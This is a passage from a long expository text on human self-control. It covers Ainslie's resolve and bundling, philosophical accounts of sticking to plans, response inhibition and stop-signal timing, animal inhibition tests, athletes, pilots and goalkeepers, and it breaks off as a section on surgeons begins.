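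According to Ainslie, the person keeps to the plan by treating this evening's choice as evidence about later ones. If he watches television now, he will expect to do so next time, and he loses the prospect of all those pages. This is *resolve*, or self-control that works because the person sees more than the present choice as being at stake. Ainslie compares it to a repeated prisoner's dilemma between a person's successive selves, each of whom cooperates only while he expects the later ones to cooperate.

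The example shows how strong the evidence must be. Let p be the chance that the professor will write on the later evenings if he writes now, and q the chance if he doesn't. Writing now costs him 6.7, and writing on the later evenings is worth 8.2 more to him than watching television on them. He should therefore write if

8.2 × (p − q) > 6.7

which requires p to exceed q by about 0.81. That is a great deal to infer from one evening. If he looks ahead to nine later evenings, a difference of about 0.48 is enough.

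The series must also have no visible end. If there really were only four evenings, the professor would have three left on the second, too few for him to choose writing over television even if he treated them as a single choice. Knowing this on the first evening, he would have no reason to write then either. Sobriety and most diets have no final day, which may be why personal rules work better for them than for tasks with deadlines.

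Two studies of bundling, by Kirby and Guastello (2001) and by Hofmeyr and colleagues (2010), found that people chose larger, later rewards more often when they chose for a series. Rats do the same. Ainslie calls the human results undramatic and attributes this to the short series and small rewards. But even a large effect would have supported only half of his theory if the first choice had bound the subject to the rest, because the professor's difficulty is that nothing binds him. Both studies also tested the effect of merely suggesting that people see the current choice as one of a series, which is closer to what resolve requires. Ainslie expects any such suggestion about an arbitrary set of choices to have only a small effect.

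Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019) looked for self-prediction more directly. Two hundred adults did long, boring tasks in two sessions a week apart. Two days before each session, they said how much they intended to do and how much they thought they would actually do. Before the first session, they also said how much they expected to revise these figures for the second. They showed little awareness that one performance would be evidence about the next. Ainslie objects that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their intentions as resolutions. The objection is reasonable, but his central mechanism still lacks a clear experimental demonstration.

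Ainslie relies partly on a thought experiment devised by his colleague John Monterosso. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now, she has little reason to resist. The same is true if the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today, because one cigarette then seems harmless. Ainslie concludes that the cigarette matters to her as a precedent, since it matters only while her future smoking is undecided. However, the angel also rules out every ordinary way in which one cigarette could lead to more, such as by reviving the craving. The example therefore shows that the smoker cares about later cigarettes, but not whether she sees this one as evidence of them or as a cause.

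Studies of relapse separate the two a little better. People who lapse after a period of success often lose much of their confidence that they can resist next time. In a 1977 experiment, Maisto and colleagues found that craving depended on whether people believed they had drunk alcohol, not on whether they had. At least some of the damage from a lapse therefore comes from how the person interprets it, much as the man in the earlier example ran less often because he expected to run less often.

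### Resolve and suppression

Ainslie distinguishes resolve from *suppression*, which blocks an impulse without reconsidering its merits. For example, someone who has decided to jump over a puddle ignores an itch until she lands, because she would get wet if she stopped mid-stride to compare scratching with jumping. Ainslie compares suppression to a chairman who keeps the floor by not calling on the other side.

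In Walter Mischel's marshmallow experiments, each child could eat one treat immediately or get two by waiting for the experimenter to return. How long they waited depended on how they thought about the treat. *The skill of self-control* (Bermúdez, 2021) reports that children whom Mischel told to think of the marshmallow as a fluffy cloud waited about 13 minutes on average, while those who thought about its chewy sweetness waited less than five. Those who imagined it was only a picture waited about 17 minutes.

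Some evidence suggests that suppression works without changing how much people value the options. In a 2010 study, Figner and colleagues disrupted activity in part of the prefrontal cortex while people chose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. The subjects chose the earlier reward more often, but their valuations of the two stayed the same. That region had apparently been helping them act on valuations they already had.

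Suppression and resolve fail in different ways. Suppression has to continue for as long as the temptation lasts, and it keeps a person's attention away from more interesting things. It is meant to stop her from asking whether it is still worth the trouble, but she is liable to ask anyway. Resolve can survive that question because it gives her something to lose, but it weakens when she finds a plausible exception. If the professor's rule is to write on every free evening, he may wonder whether an evening with a slight headache counts as free. Ainslie thinks such arguments are themselves harmful, since a bad excuse may damage the rule, though very strict rules have other drawbacks. People often use both methods, with resolve giving them a reason to keep suppressing the impulse.

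Ainslie claims that confident resolve takes no effort. His best evidence comes from Dar and colleagues, who found that Orthodox Jews who smoke during the week but never on the Sabbath have no urge to smoke that day. Flight attendants who never smoke on planes likewise felt no urge during flights. Their case is weaker evidence about resolve because the airline has made the decision for them, while the Orthodox smokers could light a cigarette on the Sabbath if they chose.

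His account drew 26 published commentaries, and the titles of several announce an objection. One is *Resolve is always effortful*, a view that the Sabbath smokers seem to contradict unless their effort came earlier, when they were learning to keep the rule. Another asks *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?* The adults whose choices fit exponential curves make this a serious question, since bundling could do nothing for them if those curves described their real preferences. A third is *Willpower is overrated*. In support of that, people who score high on self-control report fewer troublesome desires and less conscious use of self-control than others do. They may be good at avoiding temptation rather than at defeating it. (An older theory, that willpower is a fuel that runs out, has done badly in large replications.)

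### Reasons to stick to a plan

Philosophers have proposed other ways in which a past decision could matter now. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) starts from the fact that people organise their lives through partial plans that they fill in as they go. He borrows Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and who can't rank the values behind the two options. If he decides to stay and later changes his mind, each decision may express something he cares about, but he governs himself less well over time than if he had stayed.

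A possible objection is that a plan has to be stable only while the person thinks the reasons strongly favour it, which the young man never did. Bratman answers by comparing planning to acting with other people. When two people do something together, each intends that it happen partly through the other's intention, and each adjusts to the other's plans. Someone who decides in the morning how she will answer questions at an evening interview is similarly acting "together" with herself. She intends her evening self to carry out the plan, and in the evening she fills in the details to fit what she has already worked out.

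This explains what the young man loses by wavering. Temptation is a harder case for Bratman, because he also holds that a person governs herself over time only if she governs herself at each relevant moment. Ulysses successfully manages his conduct by being tied to the mast, but he isn't governing himself while the ropes hold him. If the professor really ranks television above writing that evening, it isn't obvious that he governs himself by writing. He would need to care enough at that moment about keeping to his plans to outweigh his preference for television.

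Richard Holton proposes that people should often avoid reconsidering whether to follow their plans. As Mylopoulos and Pacherie report, he and Alison McIntyre think that a weak-willed person too readily reconsiders a *resolution*, which is an intention she formed because she expected contrary inclinations. The professor might resolve on Monday to write on Friday because he knows that television will tempt him then. On Friday, the temptation gives him no reason to reconsider, because he expected it, but he should reconsider if his house is on fire. Ainslie regards this strategy as a sophisticated kind of suppression, since it protects the plan by preventing a new comparison of the options.

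Edward McClennen allows the new comparison but thinks that a rational person can be *resolute*. A resolute person chooses the plan that is best as a whole and carries it out for that reason, even if another action looks better when the time comes. McClennen describes this as a fair bargain between a person's successive selves. Bratman objects that the earlier self will no longer exist when the later one acts, so it can't respond if the later one breaks the agreement. He has raised a similar objection to Ainslie's prisoner's dilemma. Ainslie replies that nobody needs to retaliate, because a lapse gives later selves less reason to expect cooperation and therefore less reason to cooperate. McClennen can't use this reply for a plan that the person will carry out only once.

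The philosopher Gregory Kavka described such a plan in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money. If a reliable brain scan shows at midnight that you have the intention, the money will be in your account tomorrow morning, hours before you would drink the toxin. The rules forbid hiring someone to force you or making any similar arrangement.

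By tomorrow afternoon, you will either have the money or have missed it. You will have no reason to drink, since drinking will only make you ill. You know this tonight, so it seems you can't sincerely intend to drink, even though the intention would earn you a lot of money.

If you are resolute in McClennen's sense, you can win the money. Intending to drink and then drinking is far better than any other plan open to you, so you adopt it, and tomorrow you carry it out. Nothing unexpected will have happened in the meantime. To a critic this looks like an odd kind of rationality, since you would make yourself ill for no benefit at the time. McClennen can answer that the critic would never drink and so doesn't get the million.

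Bratman distinguishes the toxin case from ordinary temptation. In other work he has connected sticking to a plan with whether the person would later regret abandoning it. The professor will probably be sorry on Saturday that he watched television, but someone who takes the million without drinking the toxin will be glad she didn't drink it. On this view she has no reason to drink, and since she can foresee that, she can't form the intention to drink.

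Holton's approach gives a less definite answer. A person with a firm habit of not reopening her resolutions might intend at midnight to drink and then drink the next day without reconsidering. But the habit is sensible mainly because temptation distorts people's judgement, and her judgement that drinking is pointless isn't distorted, since she would have said the same the week before.

On Ainslie's theory, how strong a reason someone has to drink the toxin depends on whether the offer will come again. Suppose the billionaire repeats it every week. If she doesn't drink this week, she will find it hard to believe next week that she is going to, so the scan won't detect the intention. Drinking makes her ill for a day but protects her chance of the next million, so she has a good reason to do it. If the offer will never be repeated, not drinking risks only her general confidence in her own resolutions.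 That may be enough to make some people drink, but it would be easy to treat such a strange case as an exception. This seems right, because most plans that people struggle to keep are more like the weekly offer, and the advice to be resolute is most convincing when the person will need to rely on herself again.

### Resisting the strongest desire

These theories give the professor reasons to write, but there is an argument that he can't act on them while he wants television more. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* sets out the puzzle as three claims that can't all be true:

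1. If someone most strongly desires to do something and believes she is free to do it, she will try to do it, if she does anything intentionally.
2. For some period, a person most strongly desires to eat a cookie and is free to eat it.
3. During that period, she intentionally doesn't eat it.

Psychologists have a version of the same problem. *The Willpower Paradox* asks how someone can most want to eat chocolate and also want to use self-control to stop herself. In *Self-control, attention, and how to live without special motivational powers*, Watzl describes a woman outside a pastry shop who has planned to go for a run. If she really prefers a cookie to the run, self-control seems impossible, and if she doesn't, it seems unnecessary.

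Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith suggest that an agent tempted to eat cookies can keep to her plan because of a thought she didn't choose to have. If it strikes her that cookies are lumps of fat, her desire for health may keep her from eating them, even though her desire to eat was stronger. But then she seems to resist through luck, or at best a good mental habit.

Alfred Mele describes how an agent can shift the balance of her own desires. In his example, Ian is watching television and wants to go on watching more than he wants to paint the shed. Telling himself to get up is much easier than getting up, and he may want to give himself that command more than he wants not to. If he usually obeys such commands, or if the command makes him think about the shed, the balance of his desires shifts. Sripada (2012), in *How is Willpower Possible?*, objects that accounts like these allow for too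 little self-control. A man who is terrified of a dog may stand still for several minutes while wanting to run the whole time, and the balance of his desires need not have shifted.

Sripada divides the mind into two systems that can each move a person to act. The emotional system produces the desire to run. The deliberative system produces a judgement that it would be better to stay, and this judgement can set off processes that block the desire without weakening it. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* accepts the division but denies that it makes self-control possible in the strict sense. If there are several systems, something must settle which one controls behaviour, and in the best-supported models the strongest candidate wins. On those models, a person can resist a very strong desire but not her strongest one.

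Part of this disagreement is about what "strongest" means. If a person's strongest desire is by definition the one they act on, nobody ever resists it, but we learn nothing from this about how people behave. Watzl rejects that definition because he thinks a preference should help to explain a choice rather than summarise it. On his view, preferences affect action only through attention. The woman can stop her preference for the cookie from affecting what she does by turning her attention to the run, which takes no special power of will. The man with the dog could do much the same if he can keep his attention where he wants it.

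In *The atoms of self-control*, Sripada (2021) argues that a craving or a fear affects action mainly by producing a stream of *response pulses*. A response pulse is a simple state, lasting a fraction of a second, that will produce a particular response unless something stops it. The response may be a movement, a shift of attention or the recall of a memory.

Laboratory tasks produce response pulses one at a time. In one task, a cross on a screen moves to the left or right, and the subject must look the other way. Subjects understand the instruction and want to follow it, but even after hundreds of trials they feel pulled towards the cross each time and have to override the pull. In another task, subjects learn pairs of words, such as "roach" and "ordeal". Later they see the first word, and if it is in red, they must not think of the second.

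People stop response pulses with brief mental acts, such as cancelling a movement, directing their attention elsewhere or keeping a memory from coming to mind. Sripada claims that self-control over a craving consists entirely of such acts, performed in a skilled sequence. The woman outside the pastry shop looks away from the window when her eyes drift back to it, drops the thought of how the cookie would taste, and keeps her hand off the door. None of these acts targets the craving itself.

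This helps explain how a weaker motive could resist a stronger craving, since each act has to stop only one small impulse rather than overpower the whole craving. But every act has to succeed, so even someone who is very good at each one can fail if she stays in front of the window. Suppose that during a long wait the craving produces 100 separate impulses to open the door, and that she would go in if any one of them got through. If she stops each with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others, her chance of stopping them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. With a probability of 0.999, it is about 90 per cent. If the probability stays at 0.99 but she walks on sooner, so that there are only 50 impulses, her chance is about 61 per cent.

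The proposal does not explain why she performs these acts if she would rather have the cookie. It may be, as Sripada earlier answered, that her judgement can start them. Another possible explanation comes from Ainslie, who notes that people's valuations fluctuate from moment to moment. When she values the two options almost equally, she will sometimes briefly value the plan more, and she can use that moment to renew her resistance. An observer might then think that a weaker desire had been holding back a stronger one throughout.

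### Choosing and changing strategies

Bermúdez thinks Sripada's account still leaves out the person. In that account, automatic processes estimate the benefits and costs of each way of exerting control and pick the best. If that were all, exercising self-control would be like riding in a driverless car, where the passenger chooses the destination but has no say in how the car gets there.

His own example is Tom, who is saving for a house and sees a rare Burgundy on sale. Tom tries to imagine opening the door of his new home, but the wine is more vivid. He turns to his shopping list, but he is still surrounded by bottles. Finally he phones his husband, who reminds him that they have enough wine, and this works. Each strategy is reasonable, and Tom succeeds because he notices that the first two are failing.

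Bermúdez explains this with a hierarchy like the one researchers use to explain skills such as driving. A driver has a general intention to reach a town. At the next level, she chooses a lane or speed based on what she sees and feels as well as her explicit beliefs. She moves the wheel and pedals through well-practised routines. Other automatic processes monitor the results, and she sometimes notices their output, as when the steering feels heavy. Bermúdez thinks the feeling of mental effort plays the same role in self-control. It indicates that a strategy is becoming demanding, and the person can use it to decide whether to continue or try something else.

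If he is right, people who are better at choosing and revising strategies should resist temptation more successfully. Marshmallow studies provide some support, since children who tried more strategies, and more varied ones, tended to wait longer. But this is only a correlation, and a child who waits longer also has more time to try strategies. Better evidence comes from experiments on *implementation intentions*, which are plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that". Mylopoulos and Pacherie describe one in which people who planned to take their vitamins on seeing the bottle by the bed at seven in the morning were more likely to take them than people who merely intended to take them every day.

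Mylopoulos and Pacherie also model self-control on skilled movement, but they give more weight to what a person does beforehand. Their example is the tennis player Rafael Nadal. He plays Roger Federer differently from Andy Murray because he knows their weaknesses, he reads his opponent's movements as the rally unfolds, and his strokes are largely automatic. Self-control has parallels to all three. A smoker who knows she wants a cigarette after dinner can plan for the urge, which is *strategic control*. At the table she needs *situational control* to notice the packet early and turn her attention elsewhere. Some of her responses can also become automatic. In a 2011 study by Wiers and colleagues, patients with alcohol problems practised pushing a joystick away whenever they saw a picture of alcohol. They had better treatment outcomes a year later than patients who had no training or a sham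 version.

Strategic control requires self-prediction, since a person can't plan for a weakness she doesn't know about. The other two kinds of control may not require it. Mylopoulos and Pacherie accept that young children can't yet predict their own motives well enough for strategic control, but Mischel's four-year-olds could still cover their eyes. A patient who has practised with the joystick doesn't need to predict anything about himself when he next sees a bottle.

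Bermúdez concludes that people who are skilled at resisting temptation tend to need that skill less, because they learn which situations give them trouble and arrange to avoid them. This fits the finding that people with high self-control scores report using self-control less. It is less clear whether such avoidance is itself a form of self-control. *Will-powered* (2022) points out that people usually need some willpower to carry out their plans for avoiding temptation. Someone who crosses the street to avoid a pastry shop, for instance, may have to ignore the smell for the first few steps. The paper suggests that this need for willpower may be why such plans seem to be examples of self-control.

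## Stopping and withholding actions in animals and athletes

The woman outside the pastry shop can walk past ready to keep her hand off the door, or she can notice her hand moving towards it and stop. Psychologists call both *response inhibition*, which means withholding a prepared action or cancelling one already begun. They study it with tasks in which a response takes about half a second, far less time than a chess player has to reconsider a first idea she distrusts.

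In *Response inhibition and exercise*, Sato (2026) distinguishes *proactive* inhibition, which is preparing in advance to stop, from *reactive* inhibition, which is cancelling an action because of an unexpected event. Bravi, Gavazzi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Effect of different sport environments on proactive and reactive motor inhibition* that a tennis player needs both. She holds back her stroke until she has read her opponent's stance, and if she misreads it and starts too soon, she has to stop and adjust.

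Preparing to stop involves a prediction, usually about the world. The tennis player expects that the ball may go somewhere else, but she needn't predict her own behavior. She can cancel a stroke without predicting anything, as long as the signal to stop arrives in time.

### The race between going and stopping

In a *go/no-go task*, the subject presses a button as fast as possible when one signal appears and does nothing when another appears. The no-go signal is usually rare, so pressing becomes the natural response, and the experimenter counts how often the subject presses by mistake. In a *stop-signal task*, every trial begins with a signal to respond. For example, a white arrow points left or right, and the subject presses the button on that side. On about a quarter of trials, the arrow turns blue a moment later, which means the subject must not press.

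The go/no-go task mainly tests preparation and the stop-signal task mainly tests cancelling, but the stop-signal task can also involve preparation, because someone who knows that the arrow may turn blue can prepare by responding more slowly. Sato thinks the evidence is still too limited to say how far the two tasks measure different processes. Brain studies suggest that a fast pathway from the frontal cortex serves sudden stops and that a longer one serves preparation, but the two overlap.

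A successful stop leaves nothing to time, because the subject does nothing. Gordon Logan and colleagues solved this problem in 1984 by treating each stop trial as a race. The arrow starts a "go" process, which would end in a button press. The blue signal starts a "stop" process after a delay D. If the go process finishes first, the subject presses the button, and otherwise she doesn't. She therefore presses by mistake whenever

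go time < D + SSRT

where SSRT, the *stop-signal reaction time*, is how long the stop process takes.

Suppose a subject fails to stop on half of the stop trials. On trials without a stop signal, her median response time is 500 ms, so half of her responses take less than that. If the responses she fails to stop are this faster half, the stop process must finish 500 ms after the arrow appears. The blue stop signal comes on average 276 ms after the arrow, so stopping takes 500 − 276 = 224 ms.

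The method also works when the failure rate isn't 50 per cent. *Open vs. Closed Skill Sports and the Modulation of Inhibitory Control* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which the delay is 130 ms and the subject fails to stop 40 per cent of the time. The fastest 40 per cent of his ordinary responses take up to 330 ms, so his stop-signal reaction time is 330 minus 130, or 200 ms. Many experimenters keep the failure rate near 50 per cent by making the delay 50 ms longer after each success and 50 ms shorter after each failure.

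The calculation assumes that the go process runs at the same speed whether or not a stop signal comes. It should also give the same answer for cautious and hasty subjects. If the first subject slowed all her responses by 100 ms, the adjustments would lengthen the average delay by 100 ms too, and the estimate would still be 600 − 376 = 224 ms. But caution seems to affect the estimate in practice. Heppe and Zentgraf (2019), in *Team Handball Experts Outperform Recreational Athletes in Hand and Foot Response Inhibition*, timed people's responses before telling them about any stop signal. Once the signal was possible, people took about 30 per cent longer to respond with their hands, and those who slowed down more got shorter stop-signal reaction times, so a cautious group can appear better at stopping than it is.

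### Animals and transparent barriers

Animals need long training for these tasks, so researchers usually give them simpler ones. In the *cylinder task*, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the food and bumps into the front. In the *A-not-B task*, the animal repeatedly finds food under one container. The experimenter then moves the food to another container while the animal watches, and the animal fails if it doesn't search there.

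In *The evolution of self-control* (2014), MacLean and colleagues reported self-control scores for 567 animals of 36 species. The great apes did best, and a species' absolute brain size predicted its score better than its social group size or its brain size relative to its body. They suggested that larger brains had made greater self-control possible.

They had tested only seven species of bird and no crows or ravens. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws, with ten trials for each bird. The table sets their results beside some of the earlier ones:

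| Species | Correct on the cylinder task | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99.1% | 377.4 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Bonobo | 95% | 341.3 |
| Gorilla | 94.4% | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Domestic dog | 79.1% | 87.0 |

These results refute the idea that an animal needs a large brain to do well on this task. Among birds, species with larger brains still tended to do better, but even there the link is loose. Great tits, whose brains are about 3 per cent of the volume of a raven's, scored 80 per cent in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*.

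The ravens' perfect score is harder to interpret as evidence of restraint. An animal that has never encountered glass or clear plastic may walk into the tube because it doesn't know the tube is there. Four of the bird species in the earlier study improved over their ten trials, which suggests that they were learning about the tube. The ravens, crows and jackdaws had handled transparent objects since they were young and showed no such improvement. They may have had excellent control over an urge to reach straight for the food, or experience may have left them with little urge to control. Some of the crows' and jackdaws' few errors also weren't clear failures of restraint, because Kabadayi and colleagues saw birds nudge the tube or apparently explore how it was attached.

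The A-not-B results are weaker still. Each animal had just one test trial, with three containers. All five Asian elephants, whose brains are much larger than any ape's, failed, but five animals choosing at random would all fail about 13 per cent of the time ((2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.13). *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task* later reported a better result with a different test. MacLean and colleagues also counted searching the middle container as a failure of inhibition, although it had never held food, so no habit could have drawn the animal there. New Caledonian crows did much better on the task after other researchers trained them to follow a human hand, so some failures come from not following where the food went.

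*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* nevertheless uses the A-not-B scores to argue that only monkeys and apes can inhibit a strong response, because they were the only group to score above chance. But the data covered only a handful of bird species and one rodent species, too few to show that birds and rodents lack the ability.

Researchers also disagree about what "self-control" means. In *The comparative science of "self-control"*, Beran (2015) objects that the findings of MacLean and colleagues give no insight into how self-control evolved. Beran and Kabadayi and colleagues reserve the term for giving up a smaller reward now to get a larger one later, as in Mischel's marshmallow test. An animal that walks round to the end of a tube gives up nothing, because it gets the same food a moment later. Under the broader definition used here, both behaviors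 count as self-control if the animal has an impulse to overcome, but success at one is poor evidence of success at the other.

### Whether the tests measure one ability

If the tests measured a single ability, the same individuals should do well on all of them. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, reviewed 143 papers and found very mixed results on whether they do. Among 552 dogs, performance on the cylinder task correlated with performance on two tasks that involved walking round a barrier, but a similar pair of tasks showed no correlation in pheasants or in another study of wolves and dogs. Great apes hardly ever fail the cylinder task, but they succeeded only 24 per cent of the time when they had to avoid pushing a door that would knock the food out of reach.

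In the study of 36 species, those that did well on the cylinder task also tended to do well on the A-not-B task. When Völter and colleagues reanalysed the data for individual animals, they found no correlation between the two tasks. Both findings can be true if something other than restraint affects a whole species' scores. For example, apes use their hands to find food and may follow human hands more easily than birds do, which would help apes on both tasks without making the most restrained ape the best at each.

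Unreliable tests could also hide a shared ability. If an animal's score changes a lot when it repeats the same test, that score can't correlate strongly with anything else. In the standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the true correlation between two tests is 0.7 and each has a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation is only 0.28, which is usually too small to detect in a study of twenty animals. The reliability of these tests is also uncertain. Australian magpies that did well on the cylinder task as juveniles also did well as adults, but North Island robins' scores a year apart were unrelated. Loyant and colleagues therefore think it is premature to conclude that inhibition consists of many separate abilities. It is just as premature to rank species by "self-control" from the cylinder task alone.

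### Athletes

Team players often have to cancel an action they have started, as when a basketball player begins a pass and sees a defender step into its path. Athletes seem to stop a little faster than other people. According to Sato, the average difference in stop-signal reaction time in a meta-analysis is about 17 ms. Fleddermann, Reichert and colleagues (2023) report a meta-analytic difference of 0.44 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.73) in *Stop it! Relationship between sport expertise and response inhibition in elite athletes*.

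If stopping speeds in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations means that the average athlete stops faster than about 67 per cent of non-athletes. A randomly chosen athlete would stop faster than a randomly chosen non-athlete about 62 per cent of the time. The groups do differ, but they overlap too much for a coach to pick a team by stopping speed.

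Heppe and Zentgraf found a larger gap when they compared 30 professional handball players with 30 recreational athletes. The professionals took 229 ms to stop a hand response, and the recreational athletes took 262 ms. The gap was only 17 ms for foot responses, too small to be convincing with groups of that size. The professionals were not clearly faster at responding to an arrow when they never had to stop, so their advantage in stopping doesn't seem to come only from quick reactions.

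Many researchers expect the advantage to depend on the sport. In *open-skill* sports such as tennis, players respond to an unpredictable opponent. In *closed-skill* sports such as swimming, athletes repeat much the same movements at their own pace. Wang and colleagues tested 20 tennis players, 20 swimmers and 20 inactive students, all men. The tennis players stopped faster than both other groups, and the swimmers did no better than the inactive students. But Bravi and colleagues got a different result with 15 tennis players, 16 swimmers and 16 non-athletes, also all men. Both groups of athletes stopped faster than the non-athletes and did not differ from each other.

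The second study doesn't refute the first. Its swimmers had trained for about 16 years on average, compared with five in the earlier study, and long training of any kind may help. The groups were also small, because Bravi and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect as large as the one Wang and colleagues had found. If the true difference between tennis players and swimmers is 0.44 standard deviations, a study of this size would detect it less than a quarter of the time.

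Other results are also hard to fit to a simple rule about sports. Sato and colleagues found that athletes in kendo, a Japanese form of fencing, stopped faster than non-athletes whether the signal was a light, a sound or a touch. Another study found no difference among taekwondo athletes, swimmers and non-athletes, although taekwondo fighters also face unpredictable opponents.

Fleddermann and colleagues asked whether better players stop faster even among elite athletes. They tested 106 players, mostly from basketball, volleyball and ice hockey, and analysed results from 104. All played in one of Germany's top two leagues or for a national or junior national team. Each received an expertise score out of 16, based on the level they had reached, their success and experience at that level, and how competitive their sport was. Players with higher scores tended to stop faster with their hands (r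 = −0.24, 95 per cent interval −0.41 to −0.05).

In these data, a player one standard deviation higher in expertise stopped about 8 ms faster on average. Stopping times for hands and feet together accounted for 6 per cent of the variation in expertise (R² = 0.06). The expertise score also counts years of experience at the top level, and Fleddermann and colleagues note that junior players couldn't score highly on that part. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect age. The meta-analysis they cite found that athletes' level of expertise did not affect its result.

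None of these comparisons shows that sport makes people better at stopping. Children who can stop quickly may enjoy tennis more, win more often and keep playing. Competitive people may also try harder on any test that looks like a contest. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign beginners to different sports at random and test them before and after months of training.

Exercise itself can temporarily make people faster at stopping an action. In one study that Sato describes, this effect lasted for tens of minutes after moderate cycling. But cycling involves little cancelling of actions, so the result doesn't show that practice at stopping is what helps tennis players.

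### Pilots

Quick inhibition seems to matter less in flying than other abilities. *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combined 31 studies that compared pilots' results on psychological tests with how well they flew. Inhibition had a correlation of 0.16 with flight performance, with a 95 per cent interval from almost zero to 0.32. Working memory, the ability to hold and update information while using it, had a correlation of 0.40. Squaring these correlations shows that the inhibition tests account for about 3 per cent of the variation in performance and the working memory tests for about 16 per cent.

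Huang and colleagues suggest that cockpits reduce pilots' need for inhibition. Standard displays, colours and alarms already show pilots what matters, and a pilot who shuts out other information may miss something important. Pilots might still need inhibition when a faulty instrument keeps giving a false warning. If this is right, designers have arranged the cockpit so that pilots need less inhibition, roughly as the dieter needs less when she chooses to sit far from the cake.

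The figure of 0.16 is rough and may be too low, because Huang and colleagues counted a correlation as zero when a study reported only that it was not significant. They applied the same rule to working memory, though. Laboratory tests of inhibition may also fail to measure the restraint that pilots need, such as not acting on the first explanation of an alarm. The comparison shows that inhibition scores are a poor guide to who flies well, but it does not show that pilots can do without restraint.

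### Holding back in play

In a laboratory, the experimenter signals when a person should stop, and the signal is always right. A baseball batter has to decide for himself whether to stop, while the pitcher tries to mislead him. Letting a bad pitch go by counts in his favour, and four of these let him walk to first base, but letting a good one go by counts as a strike, and three strikes put him out.

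A pitch thrown at 90 miles an hour takes a little over 0.4 seconds to travel the roughly 55 feet from the pitcher's hand to the plate. If the batter needs 224 ms to cancel a swing, as in the earlier example, he must recognise a bad pitch within about the first 190 ms, before it has travelled half the distance. He may have even less time, because stopping a moving bat probably takes longer than stopping a finger. If he could stop 17 ms faster, he could watch the ball for about two more feet.

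That would be useful, but he would probably gain more by learning to read pitches earlier. Bravi and colleagues cite a study in which baseball players did better than gymnasts and track-and-field athletes on a baseball-based inhibition task, but not on a general one. Practice seems to have taught the players when to hold back rather than improved their general ability to stop.

A feint exploits an opponent's readiness to respond. Suppose a handball attacker raises his arm, and the defender can either move at once or wait to see whether the throw is real. If she moves at once, she blocks 60 per cent of real throws but loses to every feint. If she waits, she blocks only 20 per cent of real throws but deals with 70 per cent of feints. When a fraction f of the attacker's movements are feints, her chances of success are

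moving at once: 0.6(1 − f)

waiting: 0.2(1 − f) + 0.7f

Waiting is better only if f is above 4/11, or about 36 per cent. Against an attacker who seldom feints, a defender who always waits would do worse than one who falls for every feint. If a defender becomes known for waiting, attackers will feint less and throw more.

In *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (2007), Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues examined 286 penalty kicks from top leagues and championships. The goalkeepers dived left or right 268 times and saved 36 of those kicks, or 13 per cent. They stayed in the centre only 18 times but saved six, or 33 per cent. Bar-Eli and colleagues concluded that goalkeepers dive too often. Diving is the norm, so a goalkeeper probably feels worse about conceding a goal after standing still than after diving. If so, being able to cancel a movement faster wouldn't help him, because he is choosing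 to dive.

The gap between 33 and 13 per cent probably overstates what goalkeepers could gain by staying in the centre. With only 18 cases, the true save rate for staying could plausibly be from about 16 to 56 per cent. Ten of those 18 kicks went to the centre, compared with 72 of the 268 kicks at goalkeepers who dived. This may have been luck, or some goalkeepers may have stayed because they saw where the kick was going. The goalkeepers who stayed saved six of the ten central kicks and none of the other eight. In the whole sample, 29 per cent of kicks went to the centre, so a goalkeeper who stayed without knowing where the ball was going would save about 17 per cent (0.6 × 0.29), only slightly more than by diving.

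Kickers would also adapt if goalkeepers usually stayed in the centre. They would aim for the sides, where a goalkeeper who stands still saves almost nothing. The kickers in the study already had little reason to prefer the centre, since goalkeepers saved 13 per cent of central kicks and 15 per cent of the others. The fact that kickers would adapt is a good objection to always staying, but goalkeepers might still do better by staying somewhat more often, as long as kickers can't tell when they will. If this made kickers avoid the centre, goalkeepers would also benefit from having fewer places to guard.

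## Holding back the first response in surgery and games

A goalkeeper facing a penalty has less than a second to decide whether to dive. A surgeon about to cut a duct can usually take a minute to check it, and a chess player can spend half an hour on one move. The surgeon and the chess player have to hold back a judgement or a familiar next step, so the difficulty is usually in noticing a reason to stop and then finding something better to do, rather than in stopping quickly.

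### Slowing down in the operating room

Experienced surgeons carry out much of a standard operation automatically. In *Slowing down when you should* (2007), the surgeon Carol-anne Moulton and her colleagues argued that a critical part of surgical expertise is knowing when to switch to slower, more effortful thinking. They reviewed research on expertise and attention in that paper and proposed a model. The team then looked for this switch in real operations.

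The researchers interviewed 28 surgeons from several specialties at four Canadian teaching hospitals, for about an hour each. They also observed five liver, pancreas and bile duct surgeons during 29 operations, for a total of 147 hours. They sorted the transcripts and notes into themes as they collected them, and stopped when they had enough material to settle the themes.

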